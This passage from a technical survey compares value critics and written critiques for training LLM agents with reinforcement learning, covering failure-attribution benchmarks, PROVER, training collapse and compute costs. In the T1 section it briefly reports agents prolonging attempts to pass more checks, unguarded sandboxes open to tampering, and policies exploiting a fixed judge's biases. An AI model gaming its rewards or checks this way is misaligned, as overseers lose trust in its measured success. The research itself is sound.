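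### How often language models find the decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how well language models locate agents' mistakes. They introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems in which several language model agents work together. For each attempt, human experts marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

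This is hard for people too. The three annotators spent between 23 and 31 hours each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2%.

*AgenTracer* (2025) reports that even with the correct answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 found the exact step in only 31.3% and 29.5% of the automatically generated systems' failures. The paper's own 8B model, trained to locate errors, beat much larger models. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backward along the dependencies between steps, scored 46.0% on the automatically generated systems but only 29.1% on the hand-built one, whose logs are more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 18.9%, respectively.

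The latest scores come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces how each error spread. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another left a film out when reading it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16. The table gives the range over three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max:

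| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 15–18% | 46–47% | 61–73% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 32–38% | 45–50% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% | 69–72% |

With a single prompt, newer models still find the exact step less than a fifth of the time, though they get within one step almost half the time. A near miss matters more when the critique is used to assign a per-turn reward, because the reward would go to the wrong turn. Advice about the mistake may still be right when it names the neighbouring step, although HINT-SD's results suggest that agents learn more when the advice appears just before the turn it concerns.

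Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators injected one error into each of a set of successful attempts and kept those that then failed, so they know which step contains the error. On 300 of the text attempts, single prompts found the exact step 68% to 72% of the time, and DeFA found it 76% to 80% of the time.

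Injected errors can be easier to find because they leave superficial clues. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores each step without seeing the rest of the attempt. It found every error in one of the benchmark's agent systems and 95% in another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 attempts. Judges fine-tuned on these examples scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Judges that weren't fine-tuned lost at most 9 points, so they were not relying on the missing reasoning to find the error.

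On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared injected errors with ones that agents made themselves. A word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A critic trained on artificial mistakes, which are easy to label, may therefore miss natural ones. The policy's own mistakes during training are natural, so about 50% is a better estimate of a good judge's accuracy on them than the 70% or 80% on Who&When Pro.

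### Explaining a failure and assigning credit

Finding the decisive error resembles credit assignment, but the two ask different questions. Zhang's survey gives a definition that covers both. The credit for an action $a$ is

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'})\big], \qquad a' \sim q,$$

where both attempts start from the same state, $q$ supplies the alternative action, and $\rho$ specifies what happens afterward.

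The advantage compares an action with a typical action of the current policy, and assumes that policy also finishes the attempt. Who&When identifies the decisive error by replacing an action with a correct one and adjusting the later actions to be correct as well. In the shop, both methods point to turn 3, because the agent sometimes asks first and usually succeeds when it does.

If the agent always submits the modification at turn 3, its chance of success before that turn is already 0.10, the same as afterward. The advantage of the modification is then 0, even though it is still the decisive error. A perfect value critic would give no credit or blame for a mistake that the policy always makes, but a written critique could identify it. This is the clearest benefit of written critiques on tasks the agent can't yet do.

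In other cases, the advantage is more useful for training. It gives every turn a value, including the turns of successful attempts, and takes the agent's abilities into account. An expert might fix an early mistake and succeed, but if the current policy would fail later anyway, fixing that mistake won't raise the policy's success rate yet.

A number can also locate errors. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, scored each action by how much more likely it was under a model trained by reinforcement learning than under the model before that training:

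$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

They prove that this equals the advantage if the trained model is optimal for its training objective, but admit that this optimality is hard to check. Choosing the step with the lowest score was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer on the hand-built system in Who&When, although nobody had trained the models to find errors.

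The same score can predict whether a whole attempt succeeded, which is simpler than finding the turn that decided the outcome. It did this better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, for three of four agents on τ²-bench's airline tasks, but worse for three of four on the retail tasks.

### When the transcript does not determine the answer

Both critics usually work from text, which may omit something that affected the result. Zhang proves that such an omission can make it impossible to determine even whether an action's credit should be positive or negative.

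Imagine a hidden coin toss before each attempt. The text is always the same. When the coin lands heads, the agent takes action 1, when it lands tails it takes action 0, and every attempt succeeds. At least two different worlds would produce this record:

| | Heads: action 1 succeeds | Tails: action 0 succeeds | Average effect of action 1 over action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Action 0 would have failed | Action 1 would also have succeeded | +1/2 |
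| Second world | Action 0 would also have succeeded | Action 1 would have failed | −1/2 |

In the first world, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time. In the second, the reverse is true. We can't tell the two worlds apart by collecting more records of the same kind. A value critic trained on these records would forecast success for both actions and rate them equally. A written critique might favor one action, but only because of the model's prior beliefs, since the transcripts support neither.

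The example depends on the agent's choice being linked to the coin. Customer service transcripts could contain a similar link if the human staff saw a stock screen that the transcripts omit. But when an agent learns from its own attempts, its choice can't depend on a coin it never saw, because it chooses using only the text it sees and random sampling. If it tries both actions often enough, comparing their success rates gives the average effect.

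A critic can also miss the deciding turn when it reads less than the agent did. ArCHer's original critic could read only 512 tokens, and a judge may get only a summary of a long attempt. Something in the missing text can then affect the outcome without the critic seeing it. Privileged critics, which see information hidden from the agent, avoid this if that information includes what mattered.

Even with the full text, a critic can learn only an action's average effect over everything that is hidden. Whether the early modification prevented this customer's second exchange may depend on the customer's hidden script. A value critic's forecast is therefore an average over customers who look alike so far, and a confident written explanation of a single failure can go beyond what the transcript supports.

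Zhang also shows how to settle the question. To get an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, one restores the exact state before the action, runs the action and an alternative under the same conditions, and averages the difference in reward. The environment has to be restored too, so feeding the same text back to the model isn't enough. Zhang warns that a judge's scores are only a proxy until someone checks them against such runs, and this applies to value critics too.

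### PROVER: a judge chooses and the environment measures

Restoring and rerunning every turn would take a lot of compute, so *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the turns. The method, PROVER, starts from GRPO groups of eight attempts and uses only the groups with one to three successes.

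The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the shortest successful attempt and can search the failed ones. It looks for a difficulty that recurs in the failures, then selects the shortest stretch of the successful attempt that overcame it, up to four turns. PROVER restores the environment just before and just after this stretch and runs the current policy to the end eight times from each point. The estimated credit is the difference in success rates,

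$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}.$$

If it is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in that stretch. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of eight attempts in the shop succeed, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). The judge selects the question about other changes. Five of eight new runs succeed when started just before the question, and seven of eight succeed when started just after it. The question's tokens then get an advantage of 1.00, and the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75.

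Restoring the state also helps avoid rewarding lucky turns. Suppose an attempt modified the order early and succeeded only because this customer's script drops the second exchange. If PROVER restores the customer along with the script, runs started before and after the modification will usually succeed, so the modification will earn little or no bonus. A judge that only reads the transcript may credit the modification because a success followed it.

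These are the results with a 4B policy:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| CriticSearch, same judge model | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| SPO-chain (new runs at fixed points) | 94.3% | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| PROVER with random stretches | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| PROVER | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

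With a 2B policy, PROVER averaged 59.4% over the three benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for CriticSearch and 54.1% for GRPO. The controls are unusually good. Extra attempts alone didn't help GRPO, and measuring random stretches or at fixed points worked less well overall than PROVER. The benefit seems to need both the judge's choice and the measurement. The lead over CriticSearch with the 4B policy is less certain. ALFWorld has 134 test games, so 3 points is four games, and the reported averages are over three evaluation runs, which give little information about how much training runs vary.

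PROVER also checks a judge's choices against the environment, which is rare. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the stretches that GPT-5.4 mini selected had a positive measured effect, compared with 19.5% of random ones. The judge did much better than chance, but more than a third of its choices showed no benefit. Using a larger judge, GPT-5.4, led to slightly lower scores on all three benchmarks, and a 9B open model led to the best score on ALFWorld.

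Eight runs from each point give a noisy measurement. If the true success rates in the shop example are 0.60 before the question and 0.85 after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.21, almost as large as the effect. Keeping only positive estimates also adds bias. A stretch that leaves the chance of success at 50% would still get an average bonus of about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias and claim only that $\hat{\Delta}$ is unbiased before this filter is applied.

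PROVER looks for the turn that made a success possible and never directly penalises the turn that caused a failure. When all eight attempts fail, there is no success to trace, although a written critique would be most useful then. PROVER also needs an environment that can be restored exactly, so it can't be used on conversations with real customers.

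## Which method trains stably

Many of the training runs described so far collapsed, including GRPO on Sokoban, *CriticSearch* without its critic, and every NLAC run that went on long enough. Value critics and written critiques each add their own causes of failure, but some failures can affect any agent that learns from its own attempts.

### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks: a one-turn gambling game, Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop. On the gambling game and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Early in the gambling runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about what each option might mean, but later it wrote almost the same words every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a pattern that happened to earn a reward, so the next batch of attempts contains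 more of that pattern and fewer alternatives to compare it with.

With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards between attempts fell sharply at step 40, while the agent was still doing very well. This was an early warning of the collapse in average reward around step 90, when the size of the gradient also spiked. Runs rarely recovered after the gradient spiked.

On the gambling game and Sokoban, PPO's value critic delayed the collapse relative to GRPO, and PPO scored higher. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's random slips make the value of a position hard to learn. Both methods worked on WebShop.

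One remedy for training collapse is to train only on the quarter of tasks where rewards vary most between attempts. On Frozen Lake, PPO stayed stable for about 100 steps without this filtering. Keeping 75% of the tasks extended this to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less. Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 billion parameters and attempts of at most five turns, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

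The agents also wrote less reasoning as training went on. On Sokoban, it shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need more detailed rewards that take reasoning into account. Written critiques could provide these, but the study didn't test them.

Training can degenerate even while the validation score rises. In *EvoTrainer*'s (2026) experiments with a 4B software agent, the score rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, while the average number of turns rose from about 36 to 76 and the number of degenerate attempts from 23 to 194. *EvoTrainer* uses "echo trap" slightly differently, for attempts that run past 60 turns and earn no reward.

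### Poor forecasts and moving targets

A value critic that starts with poor predictions can make learning harder than having no critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) identifies the resulting errors in the advantage estimates as the central problem when the critic isn't pretrained.

Even a good critic goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the agent in the shop example learns to ask about other changes every time. Its chance of success, measured before turn 3, rises from 0.60 to 0.85, but a critic trained on older attempts still forecasts 0.60. If the critic forecasts 0.85 after the question, the question gets a credit of +0.25. The correct advantage is now 0 because the agent always asks, but the outdated forecast still reinforces the question.

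*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this dependence between the policy and the critic the main source of instability when each task gets only one attempt. Its method updates the two at different frequencies, freezes part of the critic and pretrains it on much more data. *SPO++* (2026) describes an earlier method that limits the range of values the critic can predict and trains it on Monte Carlo targets.

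### Old data and the SORL remedy

PPO usually splits a batch into several parts and updates the policy after each one. By the last part, the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this, but clipping doesn't limit the ratio when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. If such a token is now five times as likely as when the agent wrote it, PPO multiplies its update by five.

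*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) examines a 7B search agent that collapsed under token-level PPO. Just before the collapse, most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search command. Between steps 250 and 300, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls fell sharply. The gradient then exploded, and the success rate collapsed. The agent could no longer write its searches in the required format, so the tool couldn't run them.

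Their method, SORL, makes two changes. The first replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the turn:

$$w_k = \Big(\prod_{t \in \text{turn } k} \rho_t\Big)^{1/L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of tokens in turn $k$. If one token in a 50-token turn becomes five times as likely and the others don't change, the ratio for the turn is only 1.03. This reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but the success rate still dropped sharply at times.

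The second change shrinks the whole update when the data looks too old:

$$g_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\max(\lVert C \rVert,\, 1)},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $C$ is the part that clipping removed. A large $C$ suggests that the policy has moved far from the one that collected the batch.

With both changes, PPO trained steadily on two sets of search questions, where ordinary PPO peaked and then collapsed. The second change alone also stabilised GRPO, so the critic can't be the only cause of these collapses. Once both methods were stable, the value critic brought no advantage on medical questions, where an 8B model averaged 55.3% with GRPO and 53.9% with PPO.

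Old data disrupts training less in ArCHer, whose critic learns from stored turns without any probability ratio. A larger replay buffer made ArCHer's training more stable. RAGEN does use probability ratios, and its agents learned faster from fresh attempts than from batches reused for five or ten updates.

### T1: a full-size critic for a 122B agent

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a value critic at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion active per token, to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. One task is to find which of hundreds of code changes introduced a bug, then fix the bug. The agent can take more than 300 turns, but its training attempts averaged only about 10 turns at first and 21 later. To save time, the researchers launched 560 attempts at each training step and kept the first 512 to finish, which tends to drop the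 longest ones.

The reward is the number of checks the agent's work passes, divided by 20. An attempt that meets nine of ten requirements therefore earns 0.45, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0. The reward still arrives only at the end, and both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 1, so the critic is only a baseline.

The critic is a second full-size copy of the model with a value head. In each training step, the critic updates before the policy, but the policy update uses the value predictions the critic made before its own update. Otherwise the critic could have partly memorised the result of the attempt it was evaluating, which would cancel some of the advantage.

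Yang and colleagues warmed up the critic before the main run by training it together with a policy on 14,601 other terminal tasks, then keeping only the critic. Its explained variance never went negative in the main run and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps. At −33.6, using the critic makes the variance of the advantages about 35 times as large as using the average score as the baseline.

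The two critics had different tasks and rewards, so the gap between them doesn't measure only the effect of warm-up. Counting checks may also make the score easier to predict. The maximum score is 0.2 on a task with four checks and 1.75 on one with 35. A critic could predict much of this variation from the task description, before the agent acts.

The critic also has a higher learning rate than the policy. The paper describes it as 30 times the policy's, but the listed rates, $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, differ by a factor of 15. The critic's rate is instead 30 times a base rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

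The table shows the four runs with the 122B model. "Fine-tuned" is a version that had already trained on selected attempts at terminal tasks.

| Run | Starting model | Reward | Critic at the start | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 14,601 tasks | Base | Pass or fail | Untrained | 43.8% → 47.2% |
| PPO, 37,484 unfiltered tasks | Fine-tuned | Checks passed | Warmed up | 49.4% → 59.9% |
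| PPO, 15,000 filtered tasks (T1) | Fine-tuned | Checks passed | Warmed up | 49.4% → 64.0% |
| GRPO, same 15,000 tasks | Not stated | Checks passed | None | 51.7% at steps 10 and 20 |

The main run improved the agent by 14.6 points without collapsing. Scores also rose on two harder benchmarks, from 28.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard and from 23.6 to 27.9 points on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. Within Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate rose from 58% to 78% on medium tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

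Some of the improvement may come from T1's higher limits in the evaluation. In two case studies, T1 could take up to 500 turns and the fine-tuned model only 100. On the benchmark, T1 averaged 94.4 turns per task and the fine-tuned model 31.5. T1 used no more than 100 turns in either case study, but the paper doesn't report its overall score under that limit.

Reducing mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them also helped keep training stable. The two programs can split the same text into different tokens or send the same token through different parts of the model, which adds differences to the probability ratio that have nothing to do with learning. Yang and colleagues recorded the original tokens and routing choices and reused them in training, which cut the average gap in log-probability between the programs from 0.021 to 0.013. Any policy-gradient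 method could use this fix, with or without a critic.

### Accurate forecasts without a better policy

The run with the pass-or-fail reward gained only 3.4 points and never reached the 49.4% that fine-tuning alone achieved. Yang and colleagues blame the reward for much of this, since complete successes were rare on hard tasks. But the run also used different training tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic, and it did not reuse routing choices. They acknowledge that they have no run that changes only the reward.

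The trials with a 27B model are more informative about the critic. Increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times raised its explained variance from −39 to 0.11. Explained variance also turned positive sooner, at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat.

This result shows that explained variance is a limited test of a critic, because a critic can only predict what the reward measures. If most attempts at hard tasks earn 0, a critic can predict those rewards accurately without identifying which failures came closest to success.

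### Does PPO really beat GRPO in T1?

Yang and colleagues used the same reward and hardware for GRPO as for PPO, but they report only two GRPO evaluations, at steps 10 and 20. The agent solved 46 of 89 tasks both times. T1, which was trained with PPO, solved 50 at step 10, stayed between 49 and 51 from step 20 to step 60, and reached 55 at step 70 and 57 at step 110. If T1's run had also stopped at step 20, PPO would have appeared to level off too. T1 led by only three to five tasks at that point, and Yang and colleagues say repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint vary by roughly three.

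They argue that GRPO should struggle on long tasks because groups with identical outcomes provide no signal, repeating each task leaves room for fewer tasks, and every group must wait for its slowest attempt. The first reason is weaker with this reward, because failed attempts can still pass different numbers of checks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the extra weight that the reward gives to tasks with more checks.

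In Liu and colleagues' experiments on SCALE, PPO trailed GRPO in eight of ten settings. Critic size alone is unlikely to explain why this result differs from the one in *T1*. Shan and colleagues found that larger scalar critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, but nobody has tested T1 with a smaller critic. Reward density doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the GRPO run in *T1* used the same detailed reward.

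Warm-up is a more plausible explanation. An untrained critic can add noise for dozens of steps, which would hurt PPO most in a short run. T1's critic had already learned from 14,601 attempts, almost as many as T1 uses in 29 main training steps. That is more experience than the GRPO agent had by its last reported evaluation.

Task diversity probably matters too. T1 used 512 different tasks in each batch, with one attempt at each. SCALE used eight attempts per task on its two tool-use benchmarks, which gives PPO fewer different tasks to learn from. In Turn-PPO's experiments, PPO worked best with one attempt per task. RAGEN's results are less clear-cut. With the total number of attempts fixed, success rates on a version of Sokoban with new symbols were 20.2% with 32 attempts per task, 25.4% with four and 22.3% with one.

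PPO's update rule may explain as much of the difference as its critic. Liu and colleagues also tested ST-PPO, an earlier version of SORL's stabilised PPO. It beat ordinary PPO and GRPO on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop at both model sizes. With a 7B policy on ALFWorld, ST-PPO reached 92.7%, against 80.4% for PPO and 77.6% for GRPO. Ordinary PPO's poor scores are therefore weak evidence against value critics in general.

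Training on many different tasks does not necessarily require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses one attempt per task with no critic, and limits how strongly long failed attempts affect the update. The paper reports that the method scales to long runs, older data and large models. A longer comparison between this method and PPO with a warmed-up critic would better test whether long tasks need a value function.

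### How critique-based training fails

A fixed judge isn't updated when its judgments are wrong, so the policy can keep exploiting its biases. A value critic trained on outcomes would eventually lower its value estimates for messages that lead to failure.

This protection depends on the outcome reward being sound. In the 27B trials for T1, some agents prolonged their attempts to pass more checks. T1's checks also run inside a sandbox that the agent controls, and there is no way to detect tampering. Yang and colleagues rely mainly on filtering out tasks that are easy to exploit. If an agent found a way to cheat, a value critic would learn to predict a high score for cheating.

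Models that both act and write critiques can lose the ability to critique during training. The clearest case is NLAC. Hong and colleagues attribute its collapse to skills that the method prompts for but never trains.

Sharing one model need not cause this. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a single model learns both to solve reasoning problems and to judge solutions, with examples of both in each batch. This worked better than training two separate models. The paper also uses a replay buffer, because a critic trained against a changing policy can lose its ability to judge earlier kinds of answer. This suggests that NLAC might stay stable for longer if it also trained the skills it only prompts for, though reasoning problems are a much easier test than long agent tasks.

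Separate critics have had mixed results. *CriticSearch* trained stably for longer with its critic than without it, while TARL became unstable when PPO received the judge's score at the end of each turn. Neither result shows how often a policy learns to raise its judge's scores without succeeding more often at the task. Measuring that would require tracking the judge's scores and the real success rate separately throughout a long run.

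There is much less evidence on stability for written critiques than for value critics. The critique-trained agents discussed here have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of their tasks take far fewer turns than T1's longest attempts. Value critics also fail often, but their failures are better understood, and researchers have tested specific remedies for them. For now, a warmed-up value critic is the safer choice for a long training run when the outcome reward is reliable.

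## What each method costs in interaction and computation

T1 gains stability from its value critic, but the critic is as large as the policy and adds computation. Training an agent uses three separate resources, which papers often count together: interaction with the environment, model computation, and outside supervision such as reference answers or a stronger model's judgments. A method can use less of one and more of another.

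### A formula for each cost

If an agent makes $n$ attempts of $T$ turns each, the environment costs

$$C_{\text{env}} = n\,(c_{\text{reset}} + T\,c_{\text{turn}}),$$

where $c_{\text{reset}}$ is the time needed to prepare a fresh environment and $c_{\text{turn}}$ is its response time. Zhang notes that a reset can take seconds to minutes, because it may involve starting a container or a browser. In training T1, Yang and colleagues needed hundreds of sandbox-hours for each batch of 512 attempts, or tens of minutes per attempt. A value critic adds nothing to this cost, and neither does a critique of a finished transcript. GRPO increases $n$, since 128 tasks in groups of eight require 1,024 attempts.

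Model computation is easiest to compare in tokens. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing it, so

$$C_{\text{model}} = s\,(\text{tokens read} + \text{tokens written} + 3 \times \text{tokens trained on}),$$

where $s$ is the model's size relative to the policy, counting only the parameters active for each token. The formula leaves out the extra attention work that long texts require, so the totals below are underestimates.

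For $m$ tasks, outside supervision costs

$$C_{\text{sup}} = m\,c_{\text{ref}} + n\,c_{\text{judge}}.$$

Someone has to prepare a reference answer once per task, while an outside judge costs money for every attempt. A judge run on the researchers' own hardware belongs in the second formula instead. GRPO and an ordinary value critic need neither a reference answer nor a judge. A privileged value critic needs the reference material, as does CAFT's expert, which also reviews every attempt. All these methods also need a reward, which adds to the expense. For example, each of T1's 15,000 tasks comes with its own program of checks.

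### An attempt with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens

Zhang's survey mentions a SWE-bench set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. We assume that 131,000 tokens is the length of the finished transcript, that all turns are equally long, and that every critic is the same size as the policy.

For each attempt, the policy reads or writes each token once and then trains on the transcript, which takes 4 × 131,000 = 524,000 tokens of computation. GRPO adds no computation per attempt, but a group of eight attempts takes 4.2 million tokens.

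A value critic can forecast every turn in a single pass over the transcript, because its output at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Training the critic adds another 393,000, for a total of 524,000. This doubles the computation per attempt, much as Venkatraman and colleagues' critics doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym.

One retrospective critique also needs a single pass of 131,000 tokens, plus whatever the judge writes. A critique at every turn is different because the judge rereads the history each time. It reads half the transcript on average, and does so 64 times:

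$$\frac{TL}{2} = \frac{64 \times 131{,}000}{2} \approx 4.2 \text{ million tokens},$$

where $L$ is the transcript's length. Reading for the critiques of one attempt therefore takes as much computation as generating and training on a whole GRPO group.

Caching removes nearly all of this repeated processing. Inference software can store a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each critique only has to process the latest turn, about 2,000 tokens, and the total falls back to 131,000 tokens. The stored results are valid only while the judge's weights and all the earlier text stay the same, so they can't be reused if training updates the judge, the agent shortens its history, or the prompt puts a new hint before the transcript. They also take up memory while the agent waits for its environment. Writing all 64 critiques after the attempt has finished avoids that wait.

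The table shows what each method adds to the policy's own 524,000 tokens, assuming a frozen judge writes 300 tokens for each per-turn critique and 2,000 for the retrospective one.

| Addition | Read | Written | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value critic | 131,000 | 0 | 393,000 | 524,000 |
| One retrospective critique | 131,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 133,000 |
| Critique at every turn, with caching | 131,000 | 19,200 | 0 | 150,200 |
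| Critique at every turn, without caching | 4,192,000 | 19,200 | 0 | 4,211,200 |

A model can read many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time, so writing 19,200 tokens may take longer than reading 131,000. A critic that reasons at length writes even more. At GenAC's limit of 1,024 tokens per forecast, 64 forecasts could total about 65,500 tokens.

Training a language critic takes the most computation. If each of the 64 critiques becomes a training example with its own copy of the history, training processes about 12.6 million tokens per attempt, 24 times as many as the policy requires. Software that lets the examples share one copy of the transcript would avoid most of this computation. NLAC limits it by training only on sampled turns, and its replay buffer reduces the number of new attempts needed.

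These figures scale with the judge's size. If the judge has ten times the policy's active parameters, even one retrospective critique takes as much computation as two and a half further attempts. Over 45,000 attempts of this length, an outside judge would read 5.9 billion tokens if it wrote one critique per attempt, and 189 billion if it wrote one at every turn without caching.

### Monte Carlo and TD labels: AgentPRM

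Critics also differ in how much interaction their training data requires. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to score each action an agent takes by predicting the chance of success after it and how much that chance has changed since the previous action. A different method, from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), is also called AgentPRM.

They compared two ways of labelling the training data. For Monte Carlo labels, they took one attempt per task and ran 16 continuations after each step. For TD labels, which used GAE, they collected 16 ordinary attempts per task and restarted nothing. To test the resulting models, they had the agent make 64 attempts at each task and submit the one whose final step scored highest:

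| Task | Sampled tokens, Monte Carlo relative to TD | Score with Monte Carlo labels | Score with TD labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 2.8× | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| School maths, one step at a time | 1.5× | 65.0 | 74.7 |

TD labels therefore took fewer resources to produce than Monte Carlo labels and were at least as good. Zhang's survey reports a much larger gain, an eightfold increase in sample efficiency, but in the original paper that figure describes compute efficiency at test time. When used to choose among several attempts, AgentPRM was more than eight times as compute-efficient as reward models that judge only the outcome or only the chance of success.

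The Monte Carlo labels were also cruder than necessary. Xi and colleagues labelled an action as good if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, so an action whose continuations each had a 10% chance of success would get that label 81% of the time. Averaging the 16 results would have required no extra continuations and might have narrowed the gap in scores.

The WebShop and BabyAI tasks are too short to show how much TD can save. WebShop attempts had at most 6 turns and BabyAI attempts at most 20. With 64 turns, running 16 continuations after each turn would add about 32,000 turns per task, about 32 times the 1,024 turns in 16 ordinary attempts. It would also mean restoring the environment about 1,000 times per task, which would take 17 hours at a minute each. The saving is useful only if the TD labels stay accurate over 64 turns, which these experiments don't test.

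### How cheap a progress estimate can be

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, estimate each turn's contribution without writing any text. Their estimator gives every action a number $\hat{c}_t$ and learns to make the numbers add up to the final reward:

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat{c}_t - R\Big)^2.$$

PPO then uses $\hat{c}_t$ as a reward at each turn, plus 0.5 whenever the environment could carry out the action.

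In the original paper, the estimator's small network is only an output layer on a language model with 3 billion parameters, the same base model as the policy, although Zhang describes the estimator as a small network with negligible overhead. Scoring a 131,000-token attempt would therefore take a full pass through the language model, about as much computation as a retrospective critique. The estimator also needs training before reinforcement learning begins, on ten attempts per task. At this length, collecting those attempts and training on them once would take as much computation as ten GRPO attempts. The method still requires PPO's own value critic.

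On ALFWorld's unseen tasks, the full method succeeded 79.1% of the time and PPO 73.9%, a difference of seven tasks out of 134. Rewarding only executable actions, which requires no model, reached 77.6%, so the learned estimator accounts for two of those seven tasks.

*T2SPO* comes closer to estimating progress with little computation. It uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, which stays frozen and takes earlier successful attempts as its examples. This avoids training a scoring model, but the method can't estimate progress until the agent has succeeded at least once.

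### One attempt per task

GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task, and it can't use any of them until the whole group has finished. Suppose nine attempts in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes an hour. About 57% of groups of eight will then include at least one slow attempt and take an hour. Asynchronous training keeps the hardware busy by generating new attempts while the policy updates, but finished attempts still have to wait for the slowest one in their group, and the policy has changed by the time they are used.

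SAO, the method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes, using a value critic instead of the group average used in GRPO. Each batch has 128 attempts, as in the GRPO baseline, but covers 128 tasks instead of 16. On SWE-bench Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 23.0% to 29.8% with SAO and to 27.0% with GRPO, which used the same protection against outdated data. SAO therefore solved 14 more of the 500 tasks than GRPO.

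SAO used the same number of attempts per batch as GRPO but more computation. It updates its critic twice for every policy update, which in the 131,000-token example would bring the total to 1.44 million tokens per attempt, or 2.75 times GRPO's. The difference in computation is slightly smaller in practice because SAO freezes the critic's attention layers. The second critic update raised accuracy on a difficult maths test with a Python tool from 69.8% to 74.8%. The paper doesn't report how much computation pretraining the critic took.

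Switching to turn-level forecasts wouldn't reduce the critic's computation, since one pass already covers every token. In SAO's comparison on the same maths test, turn-level forecasts scored 62.8% after 400 steps, against 66.8% for token-level ones. Li and colleagues found the opposite on Sokoban, where turns depend more on a changing environment.

Without the pretraining, a 4B model in *Li²SAO* that used a Python tool for maths scored 6.0 points below GRPO after 100 steps and 1.4 points above it after 500. On maths problems answered in a single response, it was still 1.7 points behind at step 500. A short run may therefore end before the critic gives any advantage over GRPO. The paper addresses this by starting with small groups, training the critic on them, and switching to single attempts once the critic's predictions are good enough.

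*FlashREINFORCE* needs neither groups nor a critic. If it works as well on other long tasks, a critic would no longer be needed to avoid groups, so better learning alone would have to justify the critic's extra computation.

### Why the headline savings can't be ranked

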